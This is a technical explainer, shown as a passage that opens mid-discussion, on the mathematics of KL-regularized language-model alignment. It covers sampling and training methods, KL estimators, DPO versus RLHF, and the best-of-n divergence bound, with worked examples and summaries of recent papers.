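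The remaining methods act before a response is finished, so they need estimates of the soft value V. Sequential Monte Carlo extends K partial responses in parallel. After each step it weights them by exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β), copies the promising ones and drops the others. If the last step uses the true reward, errors in the intermediate values cancel along each path, so the method still reaches the right distribution when K is large enough. When K is small, a bad early estimate can eliminate every path to the best answer. The method takes K times the computation of a single response.

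Value-guided decoding keeps a single response and applies the token rule directly, with a learned estimate in place of V. It has to evaluate the estimate for many candidate tokens at each step, and no later step corrects errors in the estimate. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far such errors can move the output distribution. The bound grows with exp(2B), where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is nearly 500 million, so the bound is uninformative unless the estimates are almost perfect. The estimator also needs training data. Kanai and colleagues report that an earlier method, which steers a model's hidden states with a learned value function, used 349,000 prompts to train that function.

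Madhow and colleagues avoid scoring the whole vocabulary by applying rejection sampling to each step. With a single acceptance rule for all prefixes, the number of proposals per step can also reach exp(2B). They therefore learn a threshold that depends on the current partial output, which accepts proposals far more often but introduces a small, adjustable error. On a two-dimensional toy problem, this method matched rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer calls to the model. The saving was more modest on LLaDA, a language model that refines a whole text in steps instead of writing from left to right. On a fixed prompt, the method matched best-of-n with 20 to 40 percent fewer calls.

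### Training by policy gradient

Sampling methods pay their cost again for every response. Training pays once, and it can ignore Z because J(π) and −β KL(π‖π*) differ only by the constant β log Z and so have the same gradient. In a form that we can estimate from samples,

∇J = E[(r − β log(π/π_ref)) ∇ log π],

where the average is over responses from the current policy. Each sampled response becomes more or less likely in proportion to its modified reward. Following this gradient moves the policy toward π*, or, if the network can't represent π*, toward the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*) among those it can represent. Mathematicians call such a closest point a projection.

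Gradient ascent moves the policy toward the optimum, but may take extremely long to reach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem with one prompt, one adjustable number per response and exact gradients. The starting model gives a best response at least one time in six, so a handful of samples would find one. Yet the number of gradient steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Early in training, the mean reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and a response the policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

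A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this. To allow a reward within ε of the maximum, β has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has no noticeable effect until the probability of the best response is nearly zero. Huang and colleagues designed this problem to be hard, so we can't infer from it how often real training fails in the same way. But it is consistent with the collapse at low β in Dymetman's small experiment.

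GRPO also changes the objective by dividing each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a pass/fail reward and large groups, this maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. The closed form no longer applies directly, but setting the derivative to zero shows that an optimum with a pass rate below 1 is still a tilted policy, with β √(p(1 − p)) in place of β. This effective penalty is at most half of β and shrinks toward zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. When the reference passes 10 percent of the time, the objective keeps rising all the way to p = 1 for any β below about 0.7, so the optimum is the filtered model. At the small values of β in common use, GRPO's ideal optimum would therefore not depend on β. This conclusion is weaker in practice because groups are finite,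 and a group in which every response passes gives no training signal.

### Estimating the penalty

The exact KL divergence is also a sum over all responses, so training code estimates it from the sampled tokens. The two usual estimators are K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is π_ref/π at a token. Both equal the KL divergence on average, but programmers often prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually less noisy.

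An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. A change in the policy alters the penalty on a given response and also alters how often that response occurs. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as a plain number, it captures only the change in frequency. If it adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates, it captures only the change in the penalty itself. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out and tested all four combinations:

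| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best results |
| K1 in the loss | Zero, which leaves only noise | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong, with an extra term | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable, with weaker results |

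They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16 percent and 4 percent for Llama. Some of this gap could come from a difference in effective penalty strength, because the same β imposes a different penalty in the two versions and a larger β lowered performance in both. The failures of the other two combinations are more convincing, since we can predict from the mathematics that neither implements the penalty.

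GRPO popularized putting the K3 estimator in the loss, which changes the optimum. If each response is a single token, the gradient of this K3 term is exactly that of the forward-KL penalty, so training moves toward that penalty's optimum instead of the tilted policy. Many papers that quote the exponential formula and then train with GRPO are therefore giving the optimum of a different objective from the one they train on.

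A penalty inside the loss introduces a further error for longer responses. An early token affects the penalty on later tokens because it is part of their prefixes, but the loss penalizes each token only for its own divergence. Yao and colleagues correct this by including the log ratios of all later tokens in each token's penalty. They add this correction after computing GRPO's advantages, because normalization would distort a penalty inside the reward. In their main experiment on a large model, the correction raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and the policy stayed more varied and closer to the reference than with the usual penalty in the loss.

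The penalty can also stabilize training, a benefit the closed form doesn't cover. Large training runs often save time by generating responses with an outdated copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles using copies 5, 10 and 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, at a β of only 0.005.

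### Training by regression

Taking logarithms of the tilted policy gives an equation that must hold for every response:

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

We can treat this as a regression problem and adjust the policy until the two sides of the equation match on sampled responses. The unknown β log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it works like the intercept of a fitted line.

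One way to remove the normalizing constant is to subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another. REBEL (2024) uses this subtraction to fit differences in log ratio to differences in reward. Applying the same subtraction to pairs of responses that people have ranked leads to direct preference optimization.

The alternative is to estimate the intercept. For a given policy π, the best-fitting value is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference, which equals the reference's mean reward plus β KL(π_ref‖π). At the optimum this is exactly β log Z. In the three-response example at β = 1, the mean reward of 0.5 and the divergence of 0.267 sum to 0.767, which matches the earlier log Z of 0.768 up to rounding. Zhang builds a family of methods called KLPO on this idea and shows that REBEL is its pairwise form. Huang and colleagues place the training of the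 Kimi models in the same family. One version uses the mean reward alone as the intercept, omitting the KL term, which is small as long as the policy stays near its reference.

KLPO measures divergence from the policy that generated the data, so training can use responses from outdated copies of the policy without reweighting them. The whole-response version targets the tilted policy, but it needs several responses per prompt or another source for the intercept. With only one response, the fitted intercept absorbs the whole error, leaving no training signal. The token-level version works with one response per prompt, but it fits ordinary advantages and so has the other target described above. Zhang's paper is purely theoretical, and how well KLPO trains a large model is an open question.

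Policy gradient and regression have the same optimum if the policy class contains π* and the sampled responses cover everything the reference can produce. Otherwise their optima can differ, because policy gradient minimizes KL(π‖π*), the average of log(π/π*) over the policy's own responses, while regression minimizes the average of log²(π/π*) over the responses in the data.

The three-response example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose β is 0.5 and the model can only represent policies that give A and C the same probability. The policy gradient then converges to probabilities of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31 for A, B and C. Regression on samples from the reference, with the exact value of Z, converges to 0.11, 0.77 and 0.11. The reference produces A 60 percent of the time, so regression puts most weight on keeping A close to its small target probability, at the expense of fitting C. Both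 policies have a mean reward of 1, but the regression policy is further from the reference, so it scores 0.72 on the objective, compared with 0.88 for the policy gradient.

### What current training recipes do with the reference

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a leading open-weight model of that year, keeps a KL term in GRPO's loss. It corrects K3 with the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, which makes the gradient correct for each token taken separately. The best penalty strength varied by subject, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none could work better.

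*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies unusually long training runs, also keeps the KL penalty because it preserved variety better than the other measures tried. The paper suggests that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models without supervised fine-tuning. As training went on, however, the KL term came to dominate the loss and progress slowed, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

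*DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason with tools, sets the KL coefficient to zero. Dropping the penalty can save a lot of compute at scale, because a reference model has to process every sampled response in full (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). But dropping it isn't always safe. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, with no reference, and penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch. When it removed this penalty from GRPO on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, errors increased over the course of training.

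The closed form has different implications for each choice. If the reference is fixed and the gradient is correct, the target is π* for the chosen β, and the only uncertainty is whether training reaches it.

With resets, each round tilts the result of the last one. Huang and colleagues note that if every round reached its optimum, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to π_ref exp(t r/β), where π_ref is the original reference. This is the tilted policy for a penalty of β/t. In the three-response example, five rounds at β = 1 lead to the policy for β = 0.2, with a mean reward of 1.98. Resets therefore remove the limit on how far the policy can move from π_ref, but in the ideal case it stays within the same family of tilted policies. Responses with equal reward keep their original proportions through any number of rounds.

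Resets make training easier because every round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the target close and the gradient informative. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its target, then on most prompts every policy along the way is at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best response. For a simplified PPO with resets that trains only a linear layer on fixed features, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

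*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly compares resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and using a penalty of β/i in round i. The two methods have the same ideal policy in each round, but resets did better. The researchers credit the penalty used with resets for keeping the policy near the region found to be good in the previous round, which a weaker pull toward a distant reference doesn't do. Since the targets were identical, the difference must have come from how training approached them.

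Without a penalty, the formula no longer picks out a single policy. It can still describe the result if each update is a small KL-penalized step away from the latest policy. Such updates amount to constantly resetting the reference, so they follow the tilted policies toward the filtered model even though no fixed reference appears in the code. Ordinary gradient steps on a network's parameters don't follow this path. They favor whichever correct answer is already more common, as Sinha and colleagues show in their work on mode collapse.

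## How does the closed form lead to direct preference optimization?

The closed form gives the optimal policy for a given reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, inverts it to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal. Since every policy is optimal for some reward, we can train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation also needs a model of how people choose between two responses.

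### Turning rewards into choices

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a score and converts differences in score into probabilities. If two responses to a prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂|x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73.1 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88.1 percent. In the three-response example, people would therefore choose C over B 73.1 percent of the time and C over A 88.1 percent of the time.

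Standard RLHF has two stages. The first uses this model to fit a reward function r to comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The fit maximizes the probability of the observed choices by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). The second stage trains the policy on the learned reward with KL regularization.

### Removing the reward from the loss

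DPO merges the two stages. Taking the logarithm of the closed form and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log (π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward of π*. The second contains the sum over all responses that no computer can evaluate, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels:

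p(y_w ≻ y_l|x) = σ( β log (π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This equation gives the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models. We don't know π*, so we put the policy we are training in its place and adjust it to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices. The loss to minimize is

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log (π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ],

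where the average runs over the dataset. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the two models give to the two recorded responses, so training doesn't have to generate any text. The regression methods in the previous section cancel Z by the same subtraction, but they need a numerical reward for each response, while DPO only needs to know which response won.

In the running example with β = 1, the tilted policy's implicit rewards are log(0.279/0.6) = −0.767 for A, log(0.379/0.3) = 0.233 for B and log(0.343/0.1) = 1.233 for C. Each is the true reward minus log Z, which matches the algebra. The implicit rewards of C and B differ by 1, as their true rewards do, so the formula gives the correct 73.1 percent chance that a person prefers C to B.

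### What each update does

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[ σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)) ].

Training moves against this gradient, with β scaling the step. The term ∇ log π(y_w|x) raises the log probability of the preferred response, and −∇ log π(y_l|x) lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) is the probability, according to the current policy's implicit rewards, that a person would prefer the rejected response. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and every implicit reward is zero. If the policy favors the rejected response by 2 units of reward, the factor is 0.88, and if it favors the preferred one by 2, the factor is 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that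 the model could degenerate without this factor.

Disagreement among people stops the updates. Suppose 73.1 percent of judges prefer C to B and the rest prefer B to C. The two groups of labels push the policy in opposite directions. When C's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, each label's push is weighted by 0.269 in the larger group and 0.731 in the smaller group, so the total pushes cancel.

### Does an implicit reward limit what the policy can learn?

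Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards, despite their special form, can represent any preferences that other reward functions can. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because f(x) cancels in every comparison, and they have the same optimal policy, as shown earlier. We therefore can't tell them apart from preference data, but we don't need to in order to find the policy.

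"Direct Preference Optimization" proves that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class of rewards (those that differ only by a function of the prompt x) contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives a reward r′ whose partition function is 1. Then π = π_ref exp(r′/β) is a probability distribution, and r′ = β log(π/π_ref).

The theorem holds for every β, so if the policy can be any distribution, DPO can fit preferences equally well with a large β or a small one. β only determines which policy corresponds to the fitted reward. For example, if the preferences were generated by rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the fitted policy gives C a probability of 34 percent at β = 1 and 66 percent at β = 0.5.

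DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum if there are unlimited comparisons covering every response, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy can be any distribution. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and the consequences differ.

### When preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry

A single score per response can't describe preferences that run in a circle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75 percent of the time. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference. The score also averages over people who want different things. Liu, Fang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that this averaging can favor the majority's taste at the expense of minorities.

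RLHF has these weaknesses as much as DPO does, because both methods fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same choices. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when that model is false, as long as a best-fitting reward exists.

Azar and colleagues also tested a case with four responses. The first beat the second 99 percent of the time but lost to each of the other two 75 percent of the time. The fourth beat every rival 75 percent of the time, yet DPO picked the first at β = 0.1. The cause was more likely the sampling of pairs or the optimization than the failure of the Bradley–Terry model. When all pairs are weighted equally, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts each response's average win rate correctly, so it ranks the fourth response first.

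### When everyone agrees

A best-fitting reward is not guaranteed to exist when a preference is unanimous. If every judge prefers C to B, Bradley–Terry requires σ(r_C − r_B) = 1, which no finite gap can satisfy. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, and in the limit the policy never produces B. This limit is the same for every β, although with a larger β the policy moves less for a given reduction in the loss.

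People rarely agree unanimously on which response is better, but preference datasets often make them appear to, because many contain only one judgment per pair. Even with three independent judges per pair, if 80 percent of people prefer one response, all three judges will choose it 51 percent of the time. Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a small policy on three responses, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. At every β they tried, the policy converged to always giving the top-ranked response.

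A language model is more constrained than this toy policy because it uses the same parameters for all prompts and engineers usually stop training early. But these constraints aren't part of the objective. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model's best-fitting rewards are also infinite in principle. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice regularization keeps those rewards finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage still has an effect. DPO loses this protection because it has no second stage.

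Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes the reward. It maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, minus β times the KL divergence. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the exponential tilt can change the ratio between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/β). IPO can also learn from pairs alone, by minimizing the average of

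( log [π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β) and rises beyond that. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, and everyone prefers the first. DPO converges to always giving the first response. IPO gives it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62 percent at β = 1 and 99.3 percent at β = 0.1, so β controls the distance from the reference again.

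IPO aims for a different policy from the tilted policy of the original reward. In the three-response example, with comparisons drawn from the reference, the average win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.39, 0.62 and 0.80. At β = 1, the IPO policy gives them probabilities of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, much closer to the reference than the tilted policy's 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Part of this difference is a matter of scale, which a smaller β would correct. But win probabilities also compress large differences in reward, and no choice of β can undo that. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful of responses, so their experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show that IPO trains better language models.

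A simpler remedy is to keep the Bradley–Terry model and assume that some labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the implicit rewards of a pair should differ by log((1 − ε)/ε) rather than by infinity. For ε = 0.1, this difference is 2.2.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on π(y_w|x) and π(y_l|x) only through their ratio. If both probabilities fall but that of the rejected response falls by a larger factor, the loss still decreases, and the lost probability goes to other responses.

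Suppose the dataset for the running example compares only B and C, and people prefer C 73.1 percent of the time. At β = 1, a policy minimizes the loss if it makes C 0.906 times as likely as B. The tilted policy does this, but so does a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.900, 0.052 and 0.048. Relative to the reference, this second policy halves the probability of C, even though people preferred it, and raises the probability of A, the worst response. Its objective is −0.09, lower than the reference policy's 0.5.

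This freedom exists because Z cancels. In the closed form, Z fixes the overall level of the probabilities. Without Z, the level is fixed only if the data determine the reward differences among all the responses, since the probabilities must sum to one. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum when the comparisons cover the same responses as the reference, but they also give an example with infinitely many optima when the comparisons leave one out, so IPO doesn't solve this problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling (2023)* likewise notes that both losses limit how far the ratio of two responses' probabilities moves, but not how far each probability moves.

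Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* to argue that DPO is worse than RLHF in this respect. Their reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each and a third response zero. After one comparison between the first two, a policy that gives the third response 90 percent of the time can minimize the DPO loss, while the KL penalty in RLHF rules it out. They conclude that DPO has solutions that RLHF can't reach.

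This conclusion depends on the reference probability being exactly zero. If the reference can produce every response, each policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for some reward that fits the data equally well. In the example with B and C, a reward model trained without any comparisons involving A might rate it 2.15 above B, and RLHF would then produce the same bad policy. In practice, the two methods differ in how they set the probabilities of responses outside the data. With RLHF, these probabilities depend on how the reward model generalizes, and training applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy produces. With DPO, they depend on how updates to the recorded responses affect all the others. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such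 responses unlikely, even though its reward model also overrated some of them.

Missing data explain why the loss permits the preferred response's probability to fall, but not why training makes it fall. If each response had its own adjustable number, a gradient step on a single pair would always make the preferred response more likely. The fall therefore requires shared parameters or interference from other pairs. Two answers to the same question often share much of their wording, so an update that makes one less likely can make the other less likely too. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter model in which the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened while the log probability of the preferred ones drifted down. To counter this, some practitioners add an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred response, which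 directly pushes its probability up.

Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current policy's output during training, fills some of the gaps but not all of them, because it only compares responses that the policy produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a problem with two responses in which the reference almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best objective value for the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The same argument applies to DPO on a fixed dataset. They add a term to the loss that discourages the policy from repeating what the reference already produces, so that it tries unfamiliar responses. They prove that the number of samples needed then no longer grows exponentially with 1/β.

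### When the model can't represent the optimum

Even with perfect data, DPO and RLHF are not equivalent if the model can't represent the tilted policy. The hypothetical model in the previous section has to give A and C the same probability. At β = 0.5, its best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, with an objective of 0.88. RLHF with the exact reward would find this policy. DPO with unlimited comparisons of responses drawn from the reference converges to 0.22, 0.57 and 0.22, with an objective of 0.85. DPO fits the observed choices as closely as the restriction allows, and most of the informative choices are between A and B because the reference rarely produces C.

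Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain the difference more generally in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. RLHF minimizes reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), but they show that DPO corresponds to minimizing forward KL, KL(π*‖π). With forward KL, a model too simple to match the target spreads its probability over all the target's peaks and may put too much on the poor responses between them. Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), draws K responses from the reference model and computes two distributions over them, one from the policy's implicit rewards and one from the actual rewards. It then minimizes the reverse KL between the two, which gives the same gradient as RLHF when K is very large.

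Their theorem about DPO also concerns a version that compares K responses, with K going to infinity, whereas ordinary DPO compares two. This difference matters in the restricted example, where minimizing forward KL to the same target would give 0.37, 0.27 and 0.37, which is further from DPO's solution than the RLHF optimum is. So "DPO minimizes forward KL" is a useful guide to the many-response version but doesn't accurately describe the method most people use.

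The experiments favor EXO by a wide margin. GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts from a 2.8-billion-parameter model before and after preference training. It preferred the trained model's summaries 83 percent of the time with EXO and 57 percent with DPO. Both methods learned from the same pairs, but EXO also smoothed the labels so that no preference counted as certain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction. A second experiment is more convincing because both methods learned from the same reward model's scores. EXO won 88.5 percent of the time and the many-response version of DPO won 70 percent. In a separate test with a known reward, DPO's tradeoff between reward and KL divergence got worse when the number of responses rose from four to eight, as expected under the forward-KL account.

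A reward model can also be too simple, and this favors DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out all four cases for unlimited data and exact optimization:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
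| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model is too simple but the policy isn't, RLHF loses information in its first stage that the second can't recover, while DPO can still fit the choices directly. If the policy is too simple but the reward model isn't, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO can find a worse one, and online DPO can't always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF. If both are too simple in exactly matching ways, RLHF and DPO give equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both. Both kinds of limit are plausible, since reward models are sometimes much smaller than policies. Shi and colleagues cite one case where the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

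With limited data, the number of parameters matters as well. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO when rewards are linear in a set of features and policies' log probabilities are linear up to normalization. With n comparisons, RLHF's estimation error shrinks like √(d_R/n) and DPO's like d_P/(βn), where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy parameters. Both methods also have an error that grows with β, because the penalty keeps the policy from maximizing reward alone. DPO's best β is therefore proportional to √(d_P/n), and its total error then shrinks at the same rate. RLHF then has the advantage when the reward model needs fewer parameters than the policy. But if the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF keeps an error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce the corresponding error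 by lowering β as data accumulate.

Shi and colleagues find a larger gap when the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model fitted to use only a few features has an error of about k log d/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For 5 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, that is 35/n against 1,000/n. DPO can't exploit the irrelevance of most features because rewriting the reward in terms of the policy hides it. These rates come from simple linear models, and the size of the effect is uncertain in a network that has already learned useful features from text.

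### How DPO has fared against reinforcement learning

The first experiments suggested that DPO performed better than PPO, in addition to being simpler. Rafailov and colleagues ran them in 2023, training models of up to 6 billion parameters. When the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score for movie reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have been well short of the optimum. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58 percent of direct comparisons. When the same models summarized news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

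Later comparisons mostly favored PPO. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their dialogue and programming experiments. They attributed PPO's earlier weakness partly to its implementation, since it did much better with large batches, normalized advantages and a reference that slowly follows the policy. On Reddit summaries, Ji and colleagues found that PPO beat the model from before preference training 77 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for DPO. The early results therefore reflect how hard PPO was to tune in 2023 more than a difference between the two objectives.

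The later results don't show that the derivation of DPO is wrong either, because PPO also had fresh samples. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization (2025)* cites three 2024 papers that found DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO is. Rafailov and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They recommended using the model that generated the compared responses as the reference or, if that model was unavailable, first training a reference to imitate the preferred responses.

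DPO is still used where simplicity matters more than the last few points of performance. Lambert lists several openly documented models from 2025 that used it or a close variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, often with preferences from another AI model. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, since most large laboratories have the engineering resources to run online methods.

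## How far does best-of-n sampling move a model, and how close is it to optimal?

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without training the model. For each prompt, it draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. Here n, rather than β, controls how strongly the procedure favors high rewards. Setting n = 1 gives the reference policy, and increasing n favors high rewards more. The procedure never computes a KL divergence, but we can still ask how far the distribution of its responses is from the reference in KL divergence, and whether another policy with the same divergence would have a higher expected reward.

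### Deriving log n − (n−1)/n

The first step is to replace each response's reward with its quantile u, the probability that a fresh response from the reference scores no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 percent of what the reference produces. If no two responses tie and each has negligible probability, the quantile of a response drawn from the reference is uniform between 0 and 1.

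The best of n responses has a quantile of at most u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n uⁿ⁻¹. The uniform density is 1, so best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of a response at quantile u by n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ [log n + (n−1) log u] du = log n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du.

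Integration by parts shows that the last integral is −1/n, which leaves

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so the divergence is at most log n. The second term, which is close to 1 for large n, arises because the returned response usually falls a little short of the top.

The reward's scale dropped out in the first step. Doubling every reward, or squaring rewards that are all positive, doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the policy. The formula also gives the same value for every prompt and reference model, as long as the assumption about ties and small probabilities holds.

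A similar argument gives the win rate of best-of-n against the reference. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the reference, select the best of the first n, and compare it with the last. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 99.90% |
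| 60,000 | 10.002 | 99.998% |

For large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence, so reaching a large divergence takes many samples. Ziegler and colleagues held their model for cheerful text near 10 nats, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per response to reach that divergence.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

For several years, researchers treated the formula as exact. Stiennon and colleagues used it in their work on summarization, and many later plots of overoptimization use it for the horizontal axis. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, which can be far above the true value when the same response appears several times among the n draws.

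Their exact expression is simple. Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the reference scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If there are no ties, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

because all n draws must score no higher than y, but not all of them may score lower.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two equally likely responses, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Even a policy that always gives the better response has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the true KL never exceeds that value. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

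*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof, which explains why the formula can overstate the divergence but never understate it. We can generate a response from the three-response example by drawing a uniform number and answering A if it is below 0.6, B if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and C otherwise. Best-of-n does the same with the largest of n uniform numbers. The formula is exactly the KL divergence between the distribution of that largest number and the distribution of a single one. Turning numbers into responses discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. The formula is exact only when no information is lost, which requires a continuous range of rewards. Published curves that use the formula therefore underrate best-of-n, if anything, because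 it reached its rewards at a smaller divergence than they show.

For a language model, the formula's error depends on how likely individual responses are. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. The bound grows with n² because n draws contain about n²/2 pairs, and any pair might be a repeat. With 1,000 draws, δ has to be far below one in a million. Short factual answers often fail this condition, but long answers meet it easily. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

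The formula's value is far too high when nε is large, where ε is the probability of the top response. Best-of-n then returns the top response almost every time, so the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε), and the formula overshoots by about log(nε) − 1. In the running example, where C has a probability of 0.1, the true divergence at n = 1,000 is 2.30 nats and the formula gives 5.91.

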